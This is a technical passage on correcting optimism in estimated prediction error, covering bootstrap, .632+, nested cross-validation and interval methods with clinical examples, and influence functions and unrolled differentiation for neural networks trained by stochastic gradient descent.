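Suppose ten settings all have a true error rate of 0.30, and the analyst tests each on a different set of 100 cases. Each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.046, and the lowest of the ten averages about 0.23. In practice, this downward bias is smaller because the settings share the same test cases and make similar errors. Tsamardinos and colleagues cite experiments on real data sets with fewer than 100 cases, in which the bias in the AUC was often between 5 and 10 per cent.

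Nested cross-validation removes this bias by repeating the tuning within each fold. With 10 folds and 100 settings, it takes about 10,000 fits, whereas ordinary cross-validation takes 1,000. Tsamardinos and colleagues avoid the extra fits by bootstrapping the predictions instead of the models. They save every setting's cross-validated predictions, then draw bootstrap samples of the cases. For each sample, they pick the setting that scores best on the drawn cases and score it on the cases left out. The average of these scores estimates the chosen setting's performance. In their experiments, this estimate was about as accurate as nested cross-validation.

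An optimism bootstrap that reuses the original tuning values misses the optimism that comes from choosing them, because its refits never repeat the choice. When the tuning is repeated in each bootstrap sample, copies of one observation can fall into different cross-validation folds. A flexible setting can then score well because the model is tested on observations that were also in its training data. Keeping all copies of an observation in the same fold prevents this.

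### The test data overlap the fitting data

A bootstrap sample contains about 63.2 per cent of the original observations, because each one is absent with probability $(1-1/n)^n\approx0.368$. When the refitted model is tested on the original data, most of the test cases are therefore ones that were used to fit it.

The overlap between the bootstrap sample and the original data does little harm in a regression with few parameters, because an observation that appears twice in the sample pulls the fit about twice as hard as one that appears once. The bootstrap counts this extra pull as optimism, which makes up for the optimism that the overlap hides. A flexible learner may respond fully to the first copy of an observation and not at all to the second, in which case nothing makes up for the overlap.

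The one-nearest-neighbour classifier is an extreme case. It gives a new case the label of the most similar case in the fitting data. Suppose that a fair coin decides every label, so the inputs are useless and any classifier has a true error of 0.5. We can work out the bootstrap correction exactly for a large sample:

1. The apparent error is 0, because each case is its own nearest neighbour.
2. Each refit also has an error of 0 on its own bootstrap sample.
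3. On the original data, the refit gets the drawn 63.2 per cent right and half of the other 36.8 per cent wrong. Its error is $0.368\times0.5=0.184$.
4. The estimated optimism is $0.184-0=0.184$, and so is the corrected error.

The bootstrap correction recovers only 37 per cent of the true optimism, and neither more bootstrap samples nor more data would change that. Even the double bootstrap raises the estimate only to about 0.27. For any classifier that reproduces its training labels exactly, as many neural networks can, the corrected error is 0.368 times the error of the refitted models on cases left out of their bootstrap samples.

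### The .632 and .632+ estimators

The undrawn observations can serve as proper test data. Let $e_{\text{app}}$ be the apparent error and $e_{\text{out}}$ the average error of the refits on observations missing from their bootstrap samples. This second error is usually too high, because each refit has fewer distinct observations to learn from than the original fit had. Efron's .632 estimator, from the 1983 article, averages the two:

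$$e_{.632}=0.368\,e_{\text{app}}+0.632\,e_{\text{out}}.$$

For the nearest-neighbour classifier this gives $0.632\times0.5=0.316$, which is still far too low. In *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, Efron and Tibshirani (1997) use this example to show why the estimator needs changing, and credit it to Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone. Efron's earlier simulations included no classifier that overfits so heavily.

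Their .632+ estimator gives more weight to the undrawn observations when the overfitting is worse. It compares the gap between the two errors with the largest gap one would expect if the inputs were useless. Let $\gamma$ be the error rate when predictions and labels are unrelated. The relative overfitting rate $R$ and the weight $w$ are

$$R=\frac{e_{\text{out}}-e_{\text{app}}}{\gamma-e_{\text{app}}},\qquad w=\frac{0.632}{1-0.368R},$$

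and the estimate is $(1-w)\,e_{\text{app}}+w\,e_{\text{out}}$. To estimate $\gamma$, the analyst pairs every prediction with every label and counts the mismatches. With 12 labels of one kind, 8 of the other, and predictions in the same proportions, $\gamma$ is $2\times0.6\times0.4=0.48$.

| Estimated error | Nearest neighbour, random labels | Moderate overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent error | 0 | 0.10 |
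| Error on undrawn cases | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Error with useless inputs, $\gamma$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Relative overfitting rate, $R$ | 1 | 0.50 |
| .632 estimate | 0.316 | 0.226 |
| .632+ estimate | 0.50 | 0.255 |

In the nearest-neighbour example $R$ is 1, so the weight $w$ is also 1 and the estimate is correct. If there is no overfitting, $R$ is 0 and the weight stays at 0.632.

Efron and Tibshirani compared .632+ with leave-one-out cross-validation in 24 simulated classification problems, using only 50 bootstrap samples per data set. In a typical problem with 20 cases, the root-mean-square error of .632+ was about 80 per cent of cross-validation's, both for a linear classifier and for nearest neighbours. Averaging over many refits smooths out the jumps in cross-validation when a single prediction changes from right to wrong. In *Prediction error estimation*, Molinaro and colleagues (2005) studied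 small samples with features selected from thousands of candidates. They found that .632+ had among the lowest mean squared errors but was quite biased when the signal was strong.

### Logistic regression with selection and tuning

*Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the ordinary bootstrap correction with .632 and .632+ on the AUC of logistic regressions. The study simulated patients based on a trial of heart attack treatments. The seven ways of building the model included stepwise selection, ridge regression and the lasso, and each bootstrap refit repeated the selection and tuning.

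With about ten or more events per candidate predictor, all three corrections worked well. With three, they differed. The table gives the range of average errors in the estimated AUC across the seven ways of building the model, where a positive error means that the estimate was too optimistic:

| Candidate predictors, share of patients with the event | Patients | Ordinary bootstrap | .632 | .632+ |
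|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 predictors, one half | 48 | +0.03 to +0.04 | +0.03 to +0.04 | −0.01 to +0.02 |
| 17 predictors, one half | 102 | 0 to +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.04 | −0.01 to 0 |
| 8 predictors, one sixteenth | 384 | 0 to +0.01 | 0 to +0.01 | −0.02 to 0 |
| 17 predictors, one sixteenth | 816 | 0 to +0.01 | 0 to +0.01 | −0.01 to 0 |

The corrections did better with rare events, but mainly because the samples were larger. Getting three events per predictor takes eight times as many patients when one in sixteen has the event as when half do. Without correction, the AUC was 0.10 to 0.16 too high in the first two settings, so even the ordinary bootstrap removed most of the optimism.

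Although .632+ was less biased, it was not more accurate overall. For ridge regression, the lasso and a combination of the two, with eight predictors and half the patients having the event, its root-mean-square error was 0.07 to 0.10 at three to five events per predictor, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the other two corrections. The weight $w$ depends on an estimate of the overfitting, which varied a lot because tuning by tenfold cross-validation was unstable in such small samples. Tuning by leave-one-out cross-validation made .632+ more accurate but the ordinary bootstrap less accurate.

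### A random forest for suicide risk

Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, tested the ordinary bootstrap correction on a much larger problem. They used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. The fitting data covered 9.6 million visits between 2009 and 2014, of which 2,318 preceded a suicide. They drew 500 bootstrap samples of patients and compared the corrected performance with fivefold cross-validation and with the model's actual performance on 3.8 million visits from 2015 to 2017:

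| Measure | Bootstrap-corrected | Cross-validated | Later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.878 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Suicides found in the riskiest 5 per cent of visits | 47.2% | 33.9% | 39.2% |
| Suicides found in the riskiest 10 per cent | 63.2% | 50.5% | 53.0% |
| Suicides found in the riskiest 25 per cent | 84.4% | 75.1% | 72.1% |

Some of the gap between 0.878 and 0.811 may come from changes in patients and care after 2014. But changes over time can't explain 0.046 of it, because cross-validation gave an AUC that much lower than the bootstrap did on data from the same years. Tuning is also unlikely to explain this difference. Coley and colleagues chose among 12 settings by cross-validation and reused the chosen values in every bootstrap sample, so the bootstrap missed the optimism from tuning, but the cross-validated AUC is the best of the same 12 and has the same selection bias.

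They attribute the bootstrap's failure to the overlap, though their study could not separate the effects of the learner, the rare outcome and the number of predictors. An analyst could not have foreseen the failure from the number of events per predictor. The data contained 16 to 19 visits followed by suicide for each predictor, although several visits could belong to one person. That would have been enough for any of the corrections in Iba and colleagues' regressions. But a regression estimates one coefficient per predictor, while a forest can split the data on combinations of predictors and grow more complex as the data grow.

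The bias could also have misled someone choosing between models. Coley and colleagues fitted a second forest to half of the patients and tested it on the other half, where its AUC was 0.846. The bootstrap estimated an AUC of 0.878 for the forest fitted to all the data, which made that forest look clearly better. On the later visits, the two forests had nearly the same AUC, at 0.814 and 0.811.

### Confidence intervals after correction

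A confidence interval for a corrected performance has to match its target, which may be the performance of this fitted model or the average performance of the fitting procedure. The sample affects the corrected estimate in two ways, because it determines both the fitted model and the data used to test it. Takano and colleagues describe these effects with two influence functions, $\varphi_{\text{tr}}$ for training and $\varphi_{\text{ev}}$ for evaluation. If $C$ is the corrected estimate, then in large samples

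$$C-\text{performance of this model}\approx\frac1n\sum_i\varphi_{\text{ev}}(x_i),$$

$$C-\text{average performance of the procedure}\approx\frac1n\sum_i\big[\varphi_{\text{tr}}(x_i)+\varphi_{\text{ev}}(x_i)\big].$$

The training effect cancels in the first line because $C$ and its target both depend on the same fitted model, but it does not cancel in the second line because the target there is a fixed average.

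For the AUC, the distinction often matters little. If the logistic model is correct, the true coefficients give the highest possible AUC, so small errors in the coefficients hardly change it, and $\varphi_{\text{tr}}$ is zero under mild conditions.

The calibration slope behaves differently. For a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood, as with least squares, the slope on the fitting data is always 1, so the training and evaluation effects cancel and $\varphi_{\text{tr}}+\varphi_{\text{ev}}=0$. If a sample makes the predictors look too strong, the fitted model's predictions are too extreme for new patients, but we can't detect this from the same sample. The corrected slope hardly changes from sample to sample, even though the fitted model's true slope varies. An interval based on the variation of the corrected slope is therefore far too narrow for the true slope of this model.

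Two earlier methods from Noma and colleagues have this problem. Their location-shifted interval is the bootstrap interval for the apparent performance, shifted by the estimated optimism. Their two-stage interval repeats the whole correction in each outer bootstrap sample and takes percentiles of the corrected values.

Takano and colleagues' nested error bootstrap also corrects each outer refit with an inner bootstrap. The difference between the corrected value and the refit's performance on the original data is the error of the correction in that outer sample. The method subtracts each of these errors from the original corrected estimate, and the percentiles of the resulting values form the interval.

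A faster version needs no inner bootstrap. The analyst subtracts each draw's optimism from the apparent performance and takes percentiles of the results. The ordinary correction already produces the optimism values and the apparent performance.

Takano and colleagues applied all four methods to 2,188 heart attack patients, of whom 135 died within 30 days. The model had 17 predictors:

| 95 per cent interval | AUC (corrected estimate 0.811) | Calibration slope (corrected estimate 0.901) |
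|---|---|---|
| Location-shifted | 0.785 to 0.856 | 0.901 to 0.901 |
| Two-stage | 0.783 to 0.856 | 0.877 to 0.924 |
| Nested error | 0.776 to 0.848 | 0.755 to 1.053 |
| Nested error, cheaper version | 0.777 to 0.845 | 0.763 to 1.053 |

The intervals for the AUC are similar. The two-stage interval for the slope suggests that the model's predictions are certainly too extreme, but the nested error interval includes the ideal value of 1.

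In their simulations, with eight predictors and 40 events per predictor (2,560 patients), the two-stage intervals contained the fitted model's true calibration only about 15 to 20 per cent of the time. Across seven settings, the nested error intervals contained the true calibration slope and intercept 93.3 to 95.5 per cent of the time, and the version that needs less computation did so 89.9 to 95.3 per cent of the time. Coverage of the location-shifted intervals was near zero with three or more events per predictor. The two-stage intervals generally did worse with more data, because their width shrinks faster than the variation they need to cover.

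The two-stage intervals for calibration had nearly correct coverage when each outer sample used only one inner draw, because the simulation noise from a single draw happens to have about the same variance as the true slope of the fitted model. Averaging over more inner draws removes this noise, and coverage worsens.

Noma and colleagues had tested coverage only for the AUC, where the two-stage intervals did well except at one event per predictor. In Takano and colleagues' simulations, the nested error bootstrap was generally better for the AUC when there were few events, and the methods became similar as the number of events grew. The version that needs less computation gave intervals that were somewhat too narrow in small samples. Its intervals for the AUC were typically 84 per cent as wide as the nested ones at five events per predictor, and 97 per cent as wide at 40.

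The theory behind these intervals covers unpenalized logistic regression with predictors chosen in advance. Selection and tuning may change the influence functions, and a better interval doesn't correct bias in the estimate. In the suicide study, the interval around the bootstrap-corrected AUC ran from 0.861 to 0.890, entirely above the cross-validated interval of 0.812 to 0.851. For tuned learners, Tsamardinos and colleagues obtain intervals by bootstrapping the cross-validated predictions. In their experiments on real data, coverage was accurate or somewhat higher than intended.

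## Why is the formula hard to derive for a neural network trained by stochastic gradient descent?

The correction $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}J)/n$ describes how the minimum of a loss moves when the data change, but training a network rarely ends at a unique minimum with an invertible Hessian. To find a network's influence function, the analyst therefore has to differentiate the training process. A formula would avoid the bootstrap's refits, and 200 of them are impractical when a single fit takes days. The bootstrap also leaves much of the optimism uncorrected when the network memorises its data.

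Stochastic gradient descent starts from random parameters $\theta_0$ and takes many small steps. Each step draws a batch of $B$ training examples, averages their loss gradients $g_i$, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}g_i(\theta_t).$$

The number $\eta$ is the step size, and training ends after $T$ steps.

### Where the assumptions fail

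The derivation of the influence function $-H^{-1}g(x)$ assumes that the average gradient is zero both before and after one example is given slightly more weight. Recent work such as *Under the Influence* (2026) still starts from parameters that minimise the average loss. But people often stop training before reaching such parameters, to save computation or limit overfitting. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits for 500,000 steps. Another 500,000 steps, each using the whole training set, still lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. If an analyst removes an example from the training set of such a network and resumes training, much of the change in the parameters comes from the extra training rather than the removal, as Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions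 are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*.

Many parameter settings can also fit the data equally well, even in linear regression when there are more coefficients than observations. In that regression, gradient descent ends at the best-fitting solution closest to its starting point, so a different start gives different coefficients. The expansion used to derive the formula requires a single $\theta^*$ that the estimate approaches as the sample grows, but no such $\theta^*$ exists here.

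The Hessian usually has no inverse. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes neural networks as singular models for this reason. Before training reaches a minimum, the Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, so some directions in parameter space would subtract from the trace. Researchers often replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs and has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses. They also add a damping term $\lambda I$ to make the matrix invertible.

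The correction depends on the damping $\lambda$. If $J=H$, as in a correctly specified model, a direction with curvature $h$ contributes $h/(h+\lambda)$ to the trace. For $h=0.001$, this contribution is 0.5 with the damping Bae, Ng and colleagues used (0.001) and 0.091 with the damping Koh and Liang used (0.01). A million such directions would therefore add 500,000 effective parameters under the first value and 91,000 under the second, and the classical derivation gives no reason to prefer one value of $\lambda$.

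Finally, the fit depends on more than the data distribution. Two runs on the same data give different networks if they start from different parameters or process the examples in a different order. The fit also depends on the size of the data set. Duplicating every example leaves the distribution unchanged but doubles the number of steps in each pass through the data, so a fixed number of passes trains the network for longer.

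A formula is possible despite these failures, because GIC requires only an influence function and a score, and the terms that cancel in its derivation do so even when the average score is not zero. The analyst can fix the random choices, treat the final parameters as a function of the weights on the training examples, and differentiate that function through every training step, which is called unrolled differentiation. Averaging the resulting correction over several sets of random choices estimates the expected optimism.

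### Differentiating one training step

Give training example $k$ a weight $w$, which multiplies its gradient whenever it appears in a batch. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of $\theta_t$ with respect to $w$, evaluated at $w=1$. The starting point doesn't depend on the weight, so $r_0=0$. Differentiating the update gives

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta H_t)\,r_t-\frac{\eta}{B}\,\delta_t\,g_k(\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the average loss on the batch and $\delta_t$ is the number of times that example $k$ appears in it.

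The last term is the example's direct effect on the current step, which is zero unless the example is in the batch. The first term carries forward its effects from earlier steps. With a step size of 0.5, these effects halve at each step along a direction with curvature 1, but take about 138 steps to halve along a direction with curvature 0.01. The recursion uses Hessians without inverting them, and it does not require the parameters to be at a minimum.

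To see how this relates to the classical influence function, suppose that the gradient and the Hessian stay constant during training. Each example supplies a fraction $1/n$ of the batch on average, and the pushes add up to a geometric series:

$$r_T\approx-\frac1n\big[I-(I-\eta H)^T\big]H^{-1}g_k.$$

If every curvature $h$ is positive and $\eta h$ is below 2, the bracket tends to the identity matrix as training continues, so $n\,r_T$ tends to $-H^{-1}g_k$, the classical influence function.

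*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this result for losses with many minima. The proof assumes that training approaches a local minimum quickly enough, with step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. It also assumes that nonzero curvatures are bounded away from zero and that the gradient of example $k$ has no component along the flat directions at the minimum. Under these conditions, the derivative converges to the classical expression with a pseudo-inverse in place of the inverse, plus an unknown component along the flat directions. If training instead approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues expect the derivative to diverge.

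Under these conditions, the unknown component does not affect the optimism correction, because the correction multiplies each example's influence by that example's gradient, which has no component along the flat directions. In the earlier model whose mean is $\theta_1+\theta_2$, the gradient is the same for both parameters, so it has no component in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The pseudo-inverse gives the correct trace of 1.

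Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the convergence on a regression that predicts concrete strength. Late in training, the effects predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions had a correlation of about 90 per cent, and they agreed more closely with smaller steps. Real networks also have many directions with tiny but nonzero curvature, along which training can stop long before the limit applies.

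### An early-stopped regression

A least-squares regression with two uncorrelated predictors shows how much this matters. The predictors are scaled so that the loss, half the mean squared error, has curvature 1 for one coefficient and 0.01 for the other. Both coefficients start at zero, and gradient descent runs on the whole data set with step size 0.5.

After $T$ steps, each coefficient has covered a fraction $1-(1-\eta h)^T$ of the distance from zero to its least-squares value. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) unrolls the same recursion. The fitted values are a matrix $M$ times the responses, so the degrees of freedom are the trace of $M$, which is the sum of the two fractions:

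| Steps | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.049 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.394 | 1.39 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 0.918 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.99 |
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 2 |

After 100 steps, the fit has 1.39 degrees of freedom, while the formula at the minimum gives 2. With 100 observations and noise variance 1, the optimism of the squared error at the same inputs is 0.028, compared with 0.040 from the formula. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) interprets degrees of freedom as the size of the least-squares model with the same optimism, so this fit has the same optimism as least squares on 1.39 predictors.

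The error grows with the number of slow directions. If ten coefficients had curvature 1 and a thousand had curvature 0.01, the fit after 100 steps would have 404 degrees of freedom, but the formula would give 1,010. In this regression, stopping earlier always lowers the degrees of freedom, but strengthening other kinds of regularisation doesn't always do so. *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?* (2013) gives counterexamples from lasso and ridge regression.

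Damping can imitate early stopping if $\lambda$ has the right size. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that $\lambda=1/(\eta T)$ gives roughly the same shrinkage. In the two-parameter example, this $\lambda$ is 0.02 and gives 1.31 degrees of freedom, close to the true 1.39. The values of 0.01 and 0.001 from the earlier experiments would give 1.49 and 1.91.

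### Memory and computation

The recursion multiplies a Hessian by a vector at every step. Automatic differentiation can compute this product in about the time a gradient takes, without forming the matrix. Avoiding the full matrix is essential because, for a network with 10 million parameters, it has $10^{14}$ entries and would take up 400 terabytes at four bytes each.

Running the recursion forwards alongside training requires storing only one extra vector, however long training takes, but each example needs its own recursion. For 50,000 examples, that is about as much work as refitting the network 50,000 times for leave-one-out cross-validation.

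Running the derivative backwards from a single loss gives the effect of every example's weight on that loss in one pass. But the pass requires the parameters from every step, in reverse order. For 10 million parameters and 10,000 steps, storing them takes 400 gigabytes. In 2024, Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling on a network with more than 300,000 parameters.

Their approximation, called SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and replaces the changing Hessians and gradients in each segment with their averages. Write $\bar H$ and $\bar g$ for these averages and $K$ for the number of steps in a segment. The pushes within the segment then add up to about

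$$-\frac1n\big(I-e^{-\eta K\bar H}\big)\bar H^{-1}\bar g,$$

and each later segment multiplies what it receives by its own $e^{-\eta K\bar H}$. In the two-parameter regression, a single segment gives 0.393 for the slow direction instead of 0.394.

In most experiments, SOURCE used three segments and six saved copies of the network, and took about six times as much computation as ordinary influence functions. It handled networks with up to 120 million parameters. In tests on networks trained for only three passes through the data, SOURCE predicted the results of retraining best, and influence functions did worse than a simple method that adds up gradient products and uses no Hessian.

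A 2021 approximation that needs less computation sets the Hessians to zero, so pushes never fade. In the two-parameter regression, the coefficient with curvature 1 would then count as 50 parameters. Bae, Lin and colleagues also found in their experiments that an accurate Hessian matters.

The REPLAY algorithm computes the backward pass exactly without storing the state at every step. It saves a small number of states and recomputes the rest as needed. For $T$ training steps, it takes about $T+T\log T$ steps of computation and stores about $\log T$ states. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced the algorithm and applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

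### Early tests against retraining

Researchers have mostly used influence functions to find out which training examples affect a particular prediction. They test the estimates by removing examples, retraining the network and comparing the actual change in a test loss with the estimated change.

The first tests looked promising. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that influence functions closely matched leave-one-out retraining. They then got a correlation of 0.86 for the small, 2,616-parameter network that had not converged. This test was favourable because it used the 100 training examples with the largest predicted influence and restarted training from the fitted parameters instead of from scratch.

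Later tests gave worse results. In 2020 Basu, Pope and Feizi called influence function estimates in deep networks fragile, reporting that their accuracy depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the strength of regularisation and how the analyst approximated the inverse Hessian.

Bae, Ng and colleagues split the disagreement with retraining into five parts to find its cause. Three parts come from restarting at the fitted parameters, damping, and using a network that has not converged. The other two are the errors in the linear approximation and in solving for the inverse-Hessian product. For most of the networks they studied, these two were at least ten times smaller than the rest.

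This suggested that the calculation was accurate but answered a different question. Suppose we start from the trained network and remove one example, while keeping the predictions on the training data close to their current values and penalising movement of the parameters. Influence functions predict the result of this local adjustment well. The table gives correlations between the predicted and actual changes in test loss for networks trained on handwritten digits:

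| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the fitted parameters | Local adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The experiments removed only 20 examples, one at a time, so a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 is hard to distinguish from zero. For every network, the values in the last column are much higher than those in the other columns.

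Optimism depends on how a network trained from scratch adapts to its sample, and a local adjustment holds most of that adaptation fixed. Bae, Ng and colleagues argue that the local approach is good enough for purposes such as finding mislabelled examples, but their argument doesn't extend to optimism.

### Influence on a distribution of networks

Part of the disagreement with retraining is noise from variation between training runs. Suppose that removing one example changes a test loss by 0.001 on average, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. We would need 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it to measure the change with a standard error of 0.0005. Leave-one-out tests can therefore produce low correlations even when the predicted average effects are right.

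Mlodozeniec and colleagues account for the randomness of training by treating the trained network as a draw from a distribution. They define an example's distributional influence as the difference between the distributions of some measurement with and without that example in the training set. This can be a difference in mean, a difference in variance, or a distance between the two distributions. To predict the distribution without the example, the analyst trains several networks and shifts each one by its own unrolled derivative.

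The training example that seems most important can depend on which difference is measured. In a regression with one input, removing one example changed the average prediction at a test point the most. Removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

Calculating optimism requires only an average over training runs, but we must average the loss rather than the prediction. For squared error, variation between runs adds to the expected loss, so an example can affect the optimism without changing the average prediction.

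### More accurate derivatives since 2025

Work since 2025 has improved the predictions by computing inverse-Hessian products more accurately and by differentiating exactly through training. The usual test now is to remove random subsets of the data instead of single examples, retrain, and compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

The EK-FAC approximation to the Hessian treats the layers of a network separately and describes the curvature of each layer with smaller matrices. According to *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026), it has extended influence functions to language models with 52 billion parameters. The approximation introduces a bias that more computation can't remove. An alternative is to solve for $H^{-1}g$ iteratively by repeating

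$$v\leftarrow v-\alpha(Hv-g)$$

from $v=0$. After $k$ iterations, a direction with curvature $h$ has reached a fraction $1-(1-\alpha h)^k$ of its correct value. This is the same factor as in the early-stopped regression, so stopping the solver too soon also gives the slow directions too little weight. Reaching an accurate answer can take thousands of iterations.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combine the two approaches in a method called ASTRA. It uses EK-FAC to rescale the directions so that the iterations converge at more similar rates along them, and only hundreds of iterations are needed. Influence functions computed this way scored about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained networks. For a convolutional network, the averaged score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC alone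 to 0.6. These scores suggest that error in the inverse-Hessian product matters more than the 2022 experiments indicated, at least when predicting the effect of removing groups of examples.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use REPLAY to differentiate exactly through training. They fix the initial parameters and the data order, so that only the weights on the examples can change the result. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, later tested the same method again:

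| Test of MAGIC | Share of examples removed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Image network on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.96 |
| Image network on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues | 1% | 0.91 |
| Image network on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues | 5% | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter language model, Ilyas and Engstrom | 1% | 0.97 |
| Fine-tuning a 92-million-parameter language model, Chen and colleagues | 1% | 0.995 |
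| Fine-tuning a 92-million-parameter language model, Chen and colleagues | 5% | 0.996 |

Older methods scored about 0.25 in the first of these tests and did no better than guessing for the 2-billion-parameter model. Fixing the random choices removes the noise between runs, so the scores in these tests aren't directly comparable with ASTRA's, but they show that the derivative of a training run can accurately predict the effect of small changes in the data. The accuracy falls as the share of removed examples grows, which limits the derivative's use for imitating a bootstrap sample that omits 37 per cent of the data. The first-order correction for optimism, however, needs only the derivative itself.

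Each test prediction requires its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as long as training. Chen and colleagues use fewer passes by exploiting the fact that one pass can measure any weighted sum of influences. With 50 passes for 500 test predictions, their method scored 0.34 on the image network and 0.39 on the language model. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proves that a related approach can predict the effect of deleting data to any accuracy if training satisfies a stability condition. An error of $\varepsilon$ requires about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times the computation of ordinary training, apart from logarithmic factors. So far, Gunn has checked the condition only in a small set of experiments with a minimal language model.

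### From one example's effect to optimism

These tests measure how well a method predicts the effect of some examples on the loss of another, whereas optimism depends on the average effect of each example on its own loss. Koh and Liang computed such self-influences, $g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$, to find mislabelled examples. They flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the 4,147 training emails in a spam data set, and found the errors faster by checking the emails with the largest self-influence first than by checking those with the highest loss first. The average of these self-influences over the training set is $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}J)$, the trace in TIC.

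A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good correction, because ranks ignore scale. If every estimate is ten times too small, the rank correlation can still be 1, but the correction will also be ten times too small. The two older methods that Ilyas and Engstrom compared with MAGIC gave estimates of the wrong order of magnitude, and only MAGIC's predictions matched the actual losses without rescaling. Errors in individual influence estimates matter less for optimism if the estimates are too high as often as they are too low, because the errors then largely cancel in an average over thousands of examples.

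A method that ignores thousands of low-curvature directions can miss most of the optimism, because each one can add up to 1 to the trace, however low its curvature. Wang and colleagues found that these directions were also essential for predicting the effects of removing data.

The average also takes much less computation than the individual influences. Write $r_i$ for the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the weight of example $i$. The correction needs the sum of $g_i^\top r_i$, and the recursion for $r_i$ is linear in the pushes, so a single forward pass can handle all the examples together. Give each example a random sign $z_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and multiply its pushes by that sign. The pass returns $R=\sum_jz_jr_j$, and

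$$E\Big[\sum_iz_i\,g_i^\top R\Big]=\sum_ig_i^\top r_i,$$

because $z_iz_j$ averages 0 for two different examples and equals 1 when $i=j$. This takes one Hessian-vector product per training step and one extra vector of memory. In the simplest case, with a correct model at its minimum, the variance of the estimated parameter count is less than twice the count. For 1,000 effective parameters, the standard deviation is then below 45, or 4.5 per cent, after a single pass. Chen and colleagues use the same linearity for test predictions but do not estimate optimism.

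Early stopping adds one complication. The linearised bootstrap contained a product of sums that vanished at a minimum. In unfinished training the product remains, because raising all the weights together acts like a larger step size. The estimate of the optimism of the loss is therefore

$$-\frac1n\Big[\sum_ig_i^\top r_i-\frac1n\Big(\sum_ig_i\Big)^{\!\top}\Big(\sum_jr_j\Big)\Big],$$

and a second pass with every sign positive supplies the last sum. Repeating both passes for a few different starting points and data orders averages over the randomness of training.

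Even exact derivatives can give the wrong answer for a network that memorises its data. When a linear model has more coefficients than observations and fits every response exactly, giving an observation any positive weight leaves the fit unchanged. Every $r_i$ is therefore zero, and so is the correction. But by the covariance identity, the optimism of such a fit is $2\sigma^2$. The fit changes only when the weight reaches zero, which does not affect the derivative at weight 1.

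For squared error, differentiating with respect to the responses avoids this problem. Let $f_i$ be the model's prediction for example $i$. The gradient of half the squared error is $-(y_i-f_i)\nabla f_i$. Changing an example's weight therefore pushes the parameters in proportion to its residual, while changing its response pushes them in proportion to $\nabla f_i$, regardless of the residual. The title of *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) states this relation. In the model that fits every response exactly, the residuals are zero, but raising a response by one unit still raises its fitted value by one unit. These response derivatives sum to $n$, so Stein's formula gives the correct optimism of $2\sigma^2$.

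The same recursion and random signs work for response derivatives, with $\nabla f_i$ replacing the product of the residual and $\nabla f_i$. The analyst again must assume a noise model, and the estimate applies to new responses at the same inputs.

Both kinds of derivative require training to respond smoothly to small changes. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines don't, and that finding a smooth variant can be difficult. To avoid this problem, they often train for a few hundred steps first and differentiate only the later steps. An estimate of optimism made this way would miss whatever the network learned from the data in those first steps.

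## Can the optimism of a neural network be estimated in practice?

For most networks, held-out data give a usable estimate of the optimism, but no correction that relies on the training data alone has yet proved dependable. Approximations to the Takeuchi information criterion (TIC) rank networks well in some experiments and badly in others, and they seldom give the size of the optimism. A sampling method based on a criterion that Sumio Watanabe introduced in 2010 estimates the size more accurately, but mainly in tests on small networks. The bootstrap requires retraining the network on every resample.

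### Early tests of TIC

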